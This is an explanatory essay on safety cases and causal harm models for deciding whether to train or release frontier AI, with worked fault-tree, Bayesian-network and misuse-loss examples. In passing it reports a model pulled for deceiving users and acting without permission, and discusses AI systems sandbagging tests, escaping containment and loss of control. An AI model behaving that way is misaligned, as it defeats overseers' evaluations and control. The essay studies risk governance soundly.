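# Causal models of harm as a basis for safety cases on scaling AI

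## What safety cases, scaling decisions and causal models of harm are

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and the offshore oil industry and the railways followed after their own disasters. The regulator sets a safety goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to explain how the plant meets it.

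Researchers and AI companies now want to extend safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They disagree about what a safety case must contain before a company trains or releases a more capable model, especially whether it must explicitly describe how that model could cause a catastrophe.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, a system fails if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims, and can include test results, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and records of how the company works. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case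 holds, such as the version of the system, who can use it, the safeguards in place and the period covered.

The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing reason not to. That reason has to concern outcomes. A developer who reports that the model passed the standard tests must also explain why passing them means that the risk is low enough.

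Many authors lay the material out as claims, arguments and evidence. An invented example, with the scope added, fits on four lines:

- Claim: offering model M through a monitored online service gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon.
- Argument: a novice cannot make the weapon without completing laboratory step L, and M does not raise a novice's chance of completing L.
- Evidence: in a trial, 100 novices with M and 100 without it completed L equally often.
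- Scope: version 1 of M, which customers cannot retrain, for twelve months.

The claim on the first line serves as the objective. In this layout, "argument" means only the reasoning that connects a claim to its evidence, whereas Buhl and colleagues use the word for the whole hierarchy of claims. A full safety case combines many such units, with the claims at the top supported by those below them.

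The trial measures uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the AI system. A critic would look for defeaters, conditions that would make a step in the case fail. One is that with 100 people in each group, the trial could easily miss a rise in the success rate from 2% to 5%. Another is that M might give fuller answers to users who disguise their purpose, which nobody in the trial tried to do.

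The example is an inability argument, in which a developer argues that M is safe because it lacks a capability that the catastrophe would require. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for AI to take this form, and expect the form to stop working once models have the dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified that it will not cause serious harm. There is not yet a well-established method for supporting any of these claims.

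Experience in older industries does not settle how much safety cases achieve. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that industries adopt them because they seem sound, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. They also cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which showed how preparing a safety case can become mere paperwork.

### Scaling decisions

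A scaling decision is a decision to train a more capable model, continue a training run, or use the resulting model inside or outside the company. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, uses the phrase for the choices that AI companies' published safety policies are meant to guide. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI now separates research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

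Events in the autumn of 2026 show that a developer can make different decisions about training and release. OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and pushed ahead without asking permission. The company still hoped to train further models from the same base, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor, paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026)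 gives the main reasons as securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improving its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

A decision to release concerns a model that exists. Testers can question it, attack it and hand it to 100 novices. A decision to begin training concerns a model that does not exist yet, so the developer has to forecast what it will be able to do from earlier models, from trends, and from knowledge of the planned training process. In the invented example the evidence line disappears. The developer could run the trial with M's predecessor, but would then have to argue that M will not differ from it in any way that matters, and the point of training M is to make it more capable. (A run already under way is an intermediate case, since the developer can test saved versions of the half-trained model.)

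Other industries also write safety cases before they build the system. Nuclear regulators, for instance, approve one before they grant a licence to build. But the applicant has a design in which engineers chose every component. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI developers have no such design, because a model's internal structure comes out of an optimisation process that fits billions or trillions of numbers to data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its own assessment. Forecasts from one model to the next are weakest when such changes occur.

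Some claims about a training run can be tested in advance, because part of the danger arises during training. Thieves could steal the weights, or the model could act on the outside world while it learns. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest existing models try to break out of the containment. These tests provide evidence about the containment, but whether it would hold against a stronger model is again a forecast.

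Companies have only begun to write safety cases for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks before they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally.

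### Hazard, harm pathway, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability or tendency of a model. Harm is the damage that actually happens. A harm pathway is one sequence of causes leading from the hazard to the harm. Suppose a model can talk a novice through a laboratory step in making a pathogen. That ability is a hazard, and deaths caused by the pathogen would be the harm. In one possible pathway, someone who wants to kill many people gets access to the model, gets around its safeguards, obtains the materials, completes that step and the remaining ones, and releases the pathogen without being stopped.

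Most of that pathway lies outside the model. Habli and colleagues discuss a capability threshold (a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop) for help with biological threats. They argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause biological harm on its own, because the harm also requires a person with hostile intent and the resources to use what the model supplies. A test score is therefore not a measure of risk. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as one input to a risk calculation, whose output must be in units of harm and likelihood.

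Risk, in the definition that Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981 and that Touzet and colleagues restate, has three components: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. One can write it as a list of triplets,

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario (here, a harm pathway), $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the size of the harm. An invented list for one model might look like this:

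| What can happen | Chance per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes and releases a pathogen with the model's help | 4 in 100 million | 5,000 |
| The model escapes its operators' control and disables a power grid | 3 in 100 million | 20,000 |
| Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network | 200 in 100 million | 40 |

An analyst can check the list against the objective that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration by adding up the probabilities of the pathways that kill at least 1,000 people (simple addition is accurate enough for separate events this rare). The total is 7 in 100 million, which is below the limit of 10 in 100 million, so the model passes. If the analyst has overlooked a fourth pathway with a 5 in 100 million chance of killing thousands of people, the true total is 12 in 100 million and the model should have failed, but the analyst could not tell this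 from the table.

### What makes a model of harm causal

A harm model is an explicit causal model of one or more harm pathways, with or without numbers. It is causal if one can use it to work out how blocking a step would affect the harm. A correlation is not enough to work this out, as a graph with three nodes can show.

Let $K$ be a model's practical skill at guiding laboratory work, $S$ its score on a written biology test, and $H$ a successful attack within a year of release. Skill raises the score, and skill also makes an attack more likely. The score does nothing to anybody. The arrows therefore run

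$$S \leftarrow K \rightarrow H$$

Suppose that half of all models have the skill, and that 90% of models with it score high on the test, compared with 10% of models without it. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 2% for a model with the skill and 0.2% for a model without it. The score is then a good predictor of an attack, because the chance of one is 1.82% among high-scoring models and 0.38% among low-scoring ones, compared with 1.1% for all models together.

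Now a developer takes a model it knows nothing else about and trains it to fail the test, leaving its laboratory skill as it was. This is an intervention: someone sets the value of one node from outside, which cuts every arrow leading into that node. The usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is $do(S = \text{low})$. Because the score no longer depends on the skill, a low score no longer tells anyone anything about the skill, and

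$$P(H \mid do(S = \text{low})) = 1.1\% \quad \text{while} \quad P(H \mid S = \text{low}) = 0.38\%$$

The training did not change the risk, although a reader who knew only the correlation would have expected the risk to fall by about two thirds. If the developer had removed the skill itself, the chance of an attack would have fallen to 0.2%.

That reader could not have learned from records of scores and attacks that the training would fail, because the records fit a graph with an arrow from $S$ to $H$ equally well, and under that graph the training would have worked. Choosing between the two graphs requires knowledge from elsewhere, in this case that test scores do not hurt people. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, the usual tools for drawing harm pathways, all depend on such knowledge about what leads to what. Touzet and colleagues write that the graph in a Bayesian network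 is a strong assumption and can be difficult to validate fully.

The distinction matters for scaling because safeguards are interventions. Filtering the model's answers, checking orders for dangerous materials and deciding not to train the model at all are attempts to block a step in the pathway to harm. The value of each depends on what happens later in the pathway once that step is blocked.

### The question in dispute

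Safety cases and harm models are easy to confuse because both deal with how things go wrong. Touzet and colleagues distinguish them by purpose. Someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly for safety, while someone building a harm model tries to trace how harm could occur. The harm model can serve as evidence in the safety case, but a safety case can also rest on tests, proofs or compliance with standards, without any pathway to harm being traced.

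Published documents mix the two. Anthropic's report of August 2026 uses eight numbered claims to argue about the risk from misaligned models, much as a safety case would. It also lists specific pathways and assesses the risk of each. Its seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient", so the argument depends partly on how well the report covers the pathways.

People disagree about whether a safety case for a scaling decision must rest on an explicit harm model. Some say it must, because nobody can judge whether a risk is tolerable without tracing how the harm would happen and estimating its likelihood and size. Others hold that a structured argument can do without a full harm model, for instance by showing that the system lacks an ability that every harm pathway of a certain kind requires. A third group would guide scaling by capability thresholds and regular risk reports, with commitments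 that if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments of this kind. A fourth group distrusts prediction altogether and would rely on constraints and guarantees, such as hard limits on what a system can do or proofs that it cannot do certain things.

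## The view that a scaling decision needs a causal model of catastrophe

The plainest statement of this view comes from a forum comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post published on 14 October 2023 by Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who posts as evhub. The post defends responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a developer commits in advance to stop scaling when its models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when its safeguards are strong enough for those capabilities. The commenter objected that developers were "trying to build a safety case for a disaster that we fundamentally don't understand", because nobody knows which combinations of capabilities and uses would end badly for people, and nobody has simulated such an outcome. Without a model of such an outcome, the commenter argued, it is "very difficult" to make scaling decisions by expected utility,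 which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

The comment seems to have drawn no reply, but Hubinger did answer another commenter in the thread who raised a closely related worry. That commenter argued that besides testing for every problem anyone has thought of, a developer needs strong evidence that no catastrophic problem has been overlooked, and should pause if it cannot estimate the risk. Hubinger agreed, and hoped that future evaluations would make a developer prove it understands its AI model well enough to notice such problems. The call to pause fills a gap in the first comment, which did not say what a developer should do while it has no model of the disaster.

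The first commenter also held that safety is a property of the whole world, not of one system. Europe in 1913 looked safe to many people who lived there. By the same reasoning, no test of a single AI model would show what happens once AI systems run companies, stand for election or persuade people that they deserve rights. This makes the demand much harder to meet, because the causal model would have to cover society as well as the AI system. The 1913 example also counts somewhat against the demand, because nobody then had a working causal model of a European war, and it is not obvious that anyone could have built one.

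### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A scaling decision weighs what a more capable model would bring against the harm it might do.
2. To weigh a possible harm, one needs its probability as well as its size.
3. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind in question, so the probability cannot come from past cases. Someone has to build it up from the causal steps that would lead to the catastrophe.
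4. Capability scores are inputs to that calculation and cannot replace its result.

If all four hold, a developer that scales without a harm model does not know whether the gains are worth the risk, and neither does anyone who reviews its decision.

### Weighing gains against harm

The commenter had expected utility in mind, but the argument still applies if a regulator instead fixes a risk tolerance beforehand and checks whether the new model stays within it. That check also requires estimating the probability and size of the harm.

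Siméon Campos argued for fixed limits eleven days after Hubinger's post, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023). Campos charged that the policies lacked basic parts of risk management, understated the risks, and let companies oversell what they delivered. Ordinary risk management begins with a stated limit, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. The organisation then identifies and assesses the risks, reduces them below the limit, monitors what happens, and reports to the people exposed. According to Campos, the scaling policies skipped the limit and started with capabilities that might be symptoms of risk.

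Campos discusses a criterion based on whether a model would enable most people with a life-sciences degree to make a bioweapon. Campos asks whether it would be acceptable if only 10% could, and replies that nobody can tell without a stated limit. The criticism seems right, though a capability threshold may still be in a sensible place. The people who set it cannot show that it is unless they say how much risk they would accept below it.

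Campos also criticised a clause that allows a company to keep scaling if a less careful competitor would otherwise overtake it. The clause depends on comparing the risk from the company's own models with the risk from its competitor's. Every developer can believe that this comparison favours itself, and in Campos's view a company should not be the one to decide whether to raise a catastrophic risk for everyone else.

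### Probabilities without past cases

A clean record says very little about rare catastrophes. If $n$ models have each been in use for a year without causing one, and the yearly chance $p$ is the same for all of them, the highest value of $p$ that the record leaves plausible (at 95% confidence) solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred such models would rule out a yearly chance above about 3%. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative objective of one in ten million, which would take 30 million model-years to support in this way. Even then, the calculation assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is in doubt when a developer scales.

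Nuclear engineers once had the same difficulty. Campos quotes an account of the period before anyone had quantified reactor risk, when plants failed so rarely that nobody could say whether to expect an accident every decade or every millennium. Today the US regulator requires reactor designs to have a calculated chance of core damage of at most 1 in 10,000 per year, and the best operating plants reach about 1 in a million. Engineers can't get that last figure by counting accidents, because a fleet of 400 reactors would average only one every 2,500 years at that rate. They calculate it from the ways pumps, valves, power supplies and operators can fail together.

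Engineers use causal models of harm well beyond reactors. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe the modelling of causal dependencies between faults and failures as the "underlying science" of both safety analyses and safety cases. Engineers may start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and work back to the basic faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve. They may also start from the failure of one part and follow its effects upwards. Where a single failure would be enough to cause the hazard, they add a backup to the design. McDermid and colleagues know of no equivalent science proposed for frontier AI. To start a discussion, they suggest that developers' present practice amounts to testing capabilities and refining the model in response.

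It is less clear how far this precedent applies to AI. The engineers could see the design and knew where the machine would operate, and McDermid and colleagues stress both conditions. One of them advised on the safety of an electric car motor without reference to a particular car. A car might have one motor on the rear axle or one in each wheel, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing a single vehicle. A general-purpose AI model has vastly more possible uses than a motor. The precedent is therefore good reason to think that a safety analysis should trace causes, but weaker evidence that anyone can yet do this for a frontier model.

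Some tracing is possible, at least for misuse. Touzet and colleagues report a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to split the probability of a harmful scenario into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Model tests inform the first factor, the history of crime and terrorism informs the second, and uplift trials or expert judgement inform the third. The data on all three are poor, but much better than the data on the catastrophe as a whole.

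Still, the premise is too strong, because people can give a probability without a causal model. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a system at Anthropic's third safety level would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is very weak evidence about the risk, but it shows that such numbers are easy to produce. They are harder to dispute, because someone who thinks 5% is absurd can examine only the reputation of whoever said it. If the estimate came from a harm model, the critic could go through the steps and find the one that looks wrong.

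A more defensible version of the premise would therefore be that only a causal model yields a probability that outsiders can check. This is in line with Campos's own remedy, in which an independent body would choose forecasters, risk managers and AI specialists to predict intermediate outcomes as well as the final one and publish their method.

### What a capability score leaves out

Suppose two models get the same score on a biology test, and each raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds from 1% to 3%. Anyone can download the first model, and 50 groups a year try to use it for an attack, so it adds one successful attack a year on average. The second is available only to vetted laboratories, and an attacker gets hold of it once in twenty years, so it adds one successful attack in a thousand years, a thousandth of the first model's risk.

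According to Touzet and colleagues, an analysis based on capabilities tends to miss how attackers behave, which targets they choose, and the exact route from capability to damage. A benchmark score may also fail to isolate one capability, since success usually draws on several. Campos sees such tests as belonging mainly to the monitoring stage, where they help an organisation track risks it has already identified.

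Scoring capabilities separately also obscures the connections between them. Google DeepMind's safety framework, in the version that McDermid and colleagues discuss, sets thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the ability to speed up AI research. They observe that the last could be a common cause of danger in the other three. A model could be just below all four thresholds and still pose a combined risk that no single threshold was meant to detect.

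Hubinger was less concerned about which tests developers choose. He argued that most dangerous capabilities probably rise together, so measuring any of them should be enough, and developers can check whether the correlation holds. Another commenter in the thread replied that companies trying to pass the tests would work on suppressing the tested capabilities in particular, which would weaken the correlation. The biology test in the previous section has the same problem, because a score can stop predicting danger once a company has a reason to lower it.

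### Why a safety case cannot stand in for a harm model

Touzet and colleagues, including Campos, argue that harm models should feed into safety cases, and they give several reasons why a safety case alone is not enough. They disagree with the objection, open to someone who accepts all four premises, that a good safety case already does what a harm model would do.

The main one is that even a flawless safety case need not cover all the ways harm could come about, because its author can stop once the evidence supports the claim. In the previous section's invented case about novices and laboratory step L, the author had no reason to consider a trained biologist who could do L unaided but needed the model's help with something else.

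A safety case is also organized by which claims support which, whereas a harm model follows events in causal order. A safety case records possible failures as defeaters, each listed under the claim it would undermine. The theft of a model's weights might therefore appear under the claim about security, and the removal of safeguards by retraining under the claim about misuse. If a thief stole the weights in order to remove the safeguards, a reader would have to combine the two entries to see the whole pathway.

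Another practice is substitution, which replaces an untestable claim with a related testable one. For example, "Novices cannot make the weapon with M" becomes "novices with M did no better at step L in a trial". This may be reasonable in an argument, but the second claim only approximates the first, and a reader cannot recover the original pathway from it.

Touzet and colleagues add that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or how large a harm is. This is truer of cases that argue only that a model lacks some ability or that its safeguards work, but a case whose objective is a numerical limit on risk has to address likelihood.

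Their last reason concerns the people who write the document. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned in 2011 that a persuasive case for safety can hide failure scenarios nobody has examined, and that authors who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence against it. Leveson would have them try to show that the system is unsafe. The warning is plausible, but it applies to harm models as well. A company that wants to release its model can leave out an awkward pathway or choose a comfortable probability, and Touzet and colleagues themselves caution that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. (One arrangement they describe has developers build the models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand.)

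They also concede that when a risk is broken into factors, high confidence in the overall result still requires very high confidence in every factor, a problem that critics find in safety cases. But they claim that a harm model stays useful when confidence is low. A safety case that fails to establish safety has failed at its purpose, while an uncertain harm model can still show which step contributes most to the uncertainty and where a safeguard would help most.

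Because a general-purpose model has so many uses, Touzet and colleagues do not expect anyone to list every pathway to harm, and they advise modellers to concentrate on those that contribute most to the risk. They also expect harm models to become harder to build as AI improves, because AI systems may deliberately underperform in tests and new abilities may not show up on old benchmarks. Harm models could therefore become less reliable as the need for them grows.

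### What the law requires

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring harm models. As Touzet and colleagues note, its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explicitly calls on signatories to carry out systemic risk modelling (Measure 3.3). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the required framework as documentation of the company's technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. On that description, a company could comply by explaining how it deals with risk, without tracing how a catastrophe would happen.

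OpenAI uses a single document, in its May 2026 version, to answer both. It treats any foreseeable and material risk of severe harm as systemic, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its staff develop risk scenarios, and the company states that it models systemic risks before deployment. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. It is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation.

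On paper, this meets part of Campos's 2023 complaint, since OpenAI now has a stated scale of harm and says it estimates probabilities. However, the published tiers describe capabilities and don't include the probability of an attack or the expected number of deaths. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed into a new tier by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outside reader therefore cannot follow the reasoning from tier to risk, although the company may have a fuller model internally. OpenAI also calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except for AI self-improvement, and loss of control is close to what worried the 2023 commenter.

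The framework also has elements of a safety case. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, which a safety case would call defeaters. When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it has sometimes treated the threshold as crossed. This is a sensible way to act on poor information, and it does not require estimating a probability.

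OpenAI's framework only partly covers scaling decisions. The company applies it to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI may also assess a model during development, and can clear it for further development if it finds the risk acceptable. But the framework does not commit the company to modeling a system's harms before training begins, and the decision to begin training is the one the forum commenter most wanted to see based on such a model.

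### What the rival views deny

The other three views each reject a different part of the argument. People who would rely on a structured safety argument say a developer doesn't have to trace the whole chain of causes to limit the probability of harm, because showing that the model cannot help with one essential step may be enough.

Supporters of capability thresholds and risk reports argue that developers can use a capability score to trigger safeguards directly, without converting it into an expected number of deaths, provided they set the threshold cautiously.

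Those who prefer constraints and guarantees think the worst outcomes should not be weighed against gains, so they see no need to know how probable those outcomes are. Touzet and colleagues partly agree. They hold that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and they ask for proof in those cases.

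## How harm pathways are modelled and quantified

The calculations that nuclear engineers use for reactor accidents go back to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Researchers are now adapting both tools to AI, usually together with Bayesian networks.

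### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst writes the harm at the top, asks what would have to happen just before it, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching events whose probability someone can estimate. An AND gate joins events that must all happen. An OR gate joins events any one of which is enough. If A and B are independent,

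$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B), \qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

In an invented example, a model's weights are stolen if the alarm fails when an outsider breaks in or an insider copies the files. The yearly chance is 3% for a break-in and 2% for a dishonest insider, and the alarm fails 10% of the time. The OR gate gives a 4.94% yearly chance of at least one attempt, and the AND gate then gives about a 0.49% chance of theft. The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough for the harm. Here they are a break-in with a failed alarm, and a dishonest insider with a failed alarm. Both include the alarm failure, so improving the alarm would help against both kinds of thief.

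An event tree starts from one event, here the theft, and branches at each later event. It divides the first event's probability, which comes from the fault tree, among the possible consequences. Suppose the thief has an 80% chance of stripping out the model's safeguards and, if that succeeds, a 50% chance of using the model before anyone intervenes. Unsafe use then occurs in about 0.2% of years (0.49% × 0.8 × 0.5). The other branches end in milder outcomes, each with its own probability and harm.

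Both kinds of tree assume that the analyst can name the relevant failures in advance and that each event either happens or doesn't. The simple formulas also assume that the events are independent. Jackson and colleagues think language models are a poor fit for the assumption that failures can be named in advance, because the models can fail in ways that don't show in their output.

### Bayesian networks

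A Bayesian network can hold the same information as a tree, and the analyst can revise it as evidence comes in. It has a node for each variable and an arrow for each influence, as in the small graph of skill, test score and attack in the first section. The analyst gives each node without incoming arrows a starting probability, called its prior. Every other node gets a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for each combination of the states of its parents (the nodes whose arrows point to it).

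In another invented example, an attack's chance of success depends on whether an AI model gives the attacker strong help and on whether the target is well defended:

| AI gives strong help | Target well defended | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 1% |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 5% |
| Yes | No | 30% |

If the modeller thinks strong help is 20% likely and 60% of targets are well defended, the chance that an attack succeeds is 6.7%. Suppose testers then report that the AI model got them through a hard exercise, and that such a report is 90% likely if the model gives strong help and 10% likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule raises the probability of strong help from 20% to 69%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 11.8%. Updating also works against the direction of the arrows, so someone who learned only that one attack had succeeded would raise the probability of strong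 help from 20% to 45%.

All of this assumes that the modeller has drawn the right arrows and that they form no loops. A node's table also doubles in length with each yes-or-no parent, so a node with two such parents needs four rows and a node with ten needs 1,024.

### From an attack to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use networks to turn an AI model's test results into an expected yearly loss. For misuse, they multiply four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. With $k$ steps in the attack,

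$$\text{yearly loss} = \text{actors} \times \text{attempts} \times (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k) \times \text{harm}$$

The table applies this to an invented three-step attack.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Chance of step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 11% |
| Chance of step 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 14% |
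| Chance of step 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Harm per success | $50m | $50m | 1 | 0% |
| Yearly loss | $40m | $202.5m | 5.06 | 100% |

Without AI, attackers make 20 attempts a year and 4% succeed, which gives 0.8 successful attacks a year. With AI, they make 45 attempts a year and 9% succeed, which gives 4.05.

The last column needs some explanation. Because the factors multiply, there is no obvious way to divide the extra $162.5 million among them. The rise in the number of actors adds $20 million if it comes before the other changes and $67.5 million if it comes after them. In their companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur. (Related papers cite this report as Barrett et al.) Applied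 to the logarithm of the loss, the method reduces to a simple formula when every factor rises or stays the same:

$$\text{share of factor } i = \frac{\ln(\text{multiplier of factor } i)}{\ln(\text{multiplier of the whole loss})}$$

The probability of success accounts for half the rise, making it the largest of the four drivers, and half of its contribution comes from step 3. Actors and attempts together account for the other half of the rise, so a defender who looked only at improvements in each attack would miss much of the change. In the model, a safeguard would help most at step 3. Bringing that step's probability back to 0.2 would cut the yearly loss from $202.5 million to $135 million, while bringing step 1's back to 0.5 would cut it only to about $169 million.

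The choice of output also affects how large the increase in risk appears. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year less than doubles, from 56% to 99%, even though the expected loss grows fivefold.

### The six steps of the scenario method

Real models require many more judgements than this, and Murray and colleagues organise them into six steps. The modeller first chooses scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Murray and colleagues' lists for cyber offence give 560 possible combinations. For the cyber report, they kept the nine they judged most important, based on history, plausibility and the likely effect of AI. These range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

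The second step breaks each scenario into the four factors and breaks down the probability of success by stage. The cyber report draws on MITRE ATT&CK for these stages, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do under 14 objectives. The model includes a stage only if failing at it would defeat the attack. Besides AND and OR gates, the method has a CHOICE gate for cases where the attacker can try only one of several alternatives. If two independent methods work 30% and 40% of the time, an attacker who can try both succeeds 58% of the time, and one who has to choose succeeds at most 40% of the time.

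More detail does not always improve the model. An expert estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually turn out, while a list of specific methods is bound to leave some out. Experts estimating very narrow steps may also have different attacks in mind, so their combined estimates may not match any real attack.

In the third step, the modeller estimates the baseline, meaning the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. This estimate draws on past frequencies, case studies and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer and three false values.

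The fourth step is to pick a key risk indicator, a measurement of AI that substitutes for missing evidence about real attacks. The cyber report uses Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team rejected most of the other benchmarks it looked at, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. Neither chosen benchmark tests whether AI can manipulate people, which some of the scenarios depend on.

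Next, experts link the indicator to the factors. They imagine an AI model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty and usually fails at harder ones, and they estimate each factor assuming attackers have this model. Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. After a discussion, the experts estimate again. A single ransomware scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 of these estimates from each expert.

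This fifth step matters most for scaling decisions. Because the experts estimate the effect of a hypothetical model, a developer could forecast the benchmark score of a model it hasn't trained yet and look up the corresponding risk. But the mapping stops at the benchmark's hardest task, so the method assigns the same risk to a model that can barely solve the whole benchmark and one that is far more capable.

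Finally, the modeller turns the answers into probability distributions and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for every factor, works out the yearly loss, and repeats this many times, which produces a range of losses with a probability for each part of it. Probabilities get a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Quantities get a PERT distribution, a related curve with the mean

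$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

where $m$ is the most likely value and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible ones. If the best guess is 10 actors but the number could be anything from 5 to 40, the mean is 14.2.

The resulting range shows how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. In the invented baseline, for example, the average is $40 million a year, but 44% of years have no successful attack.

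### What the cyber models found

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached went through this procedure for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. One human expert then looked for implausible values. The report compares two levels of AI capability with the baseline. The lower level is the state of the art in October 2025, which solved a little over half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. The higher level is an AI model that solves both benchmarks completely. For both levels, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can fully use the model's dangerous abilities, as if it had no safeguards.

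In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the 2025 level raised the expected yearly loss, with the largest proportional rise in phishing by amateurs. AI that could solve both benchmarks raised it further. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The team found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware attackers move on to larger and better-defended targets. The results were mixed for critical infrastructure, where the number of actors attacking large facilities grew faster than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities grew more slowly than those on small ones.

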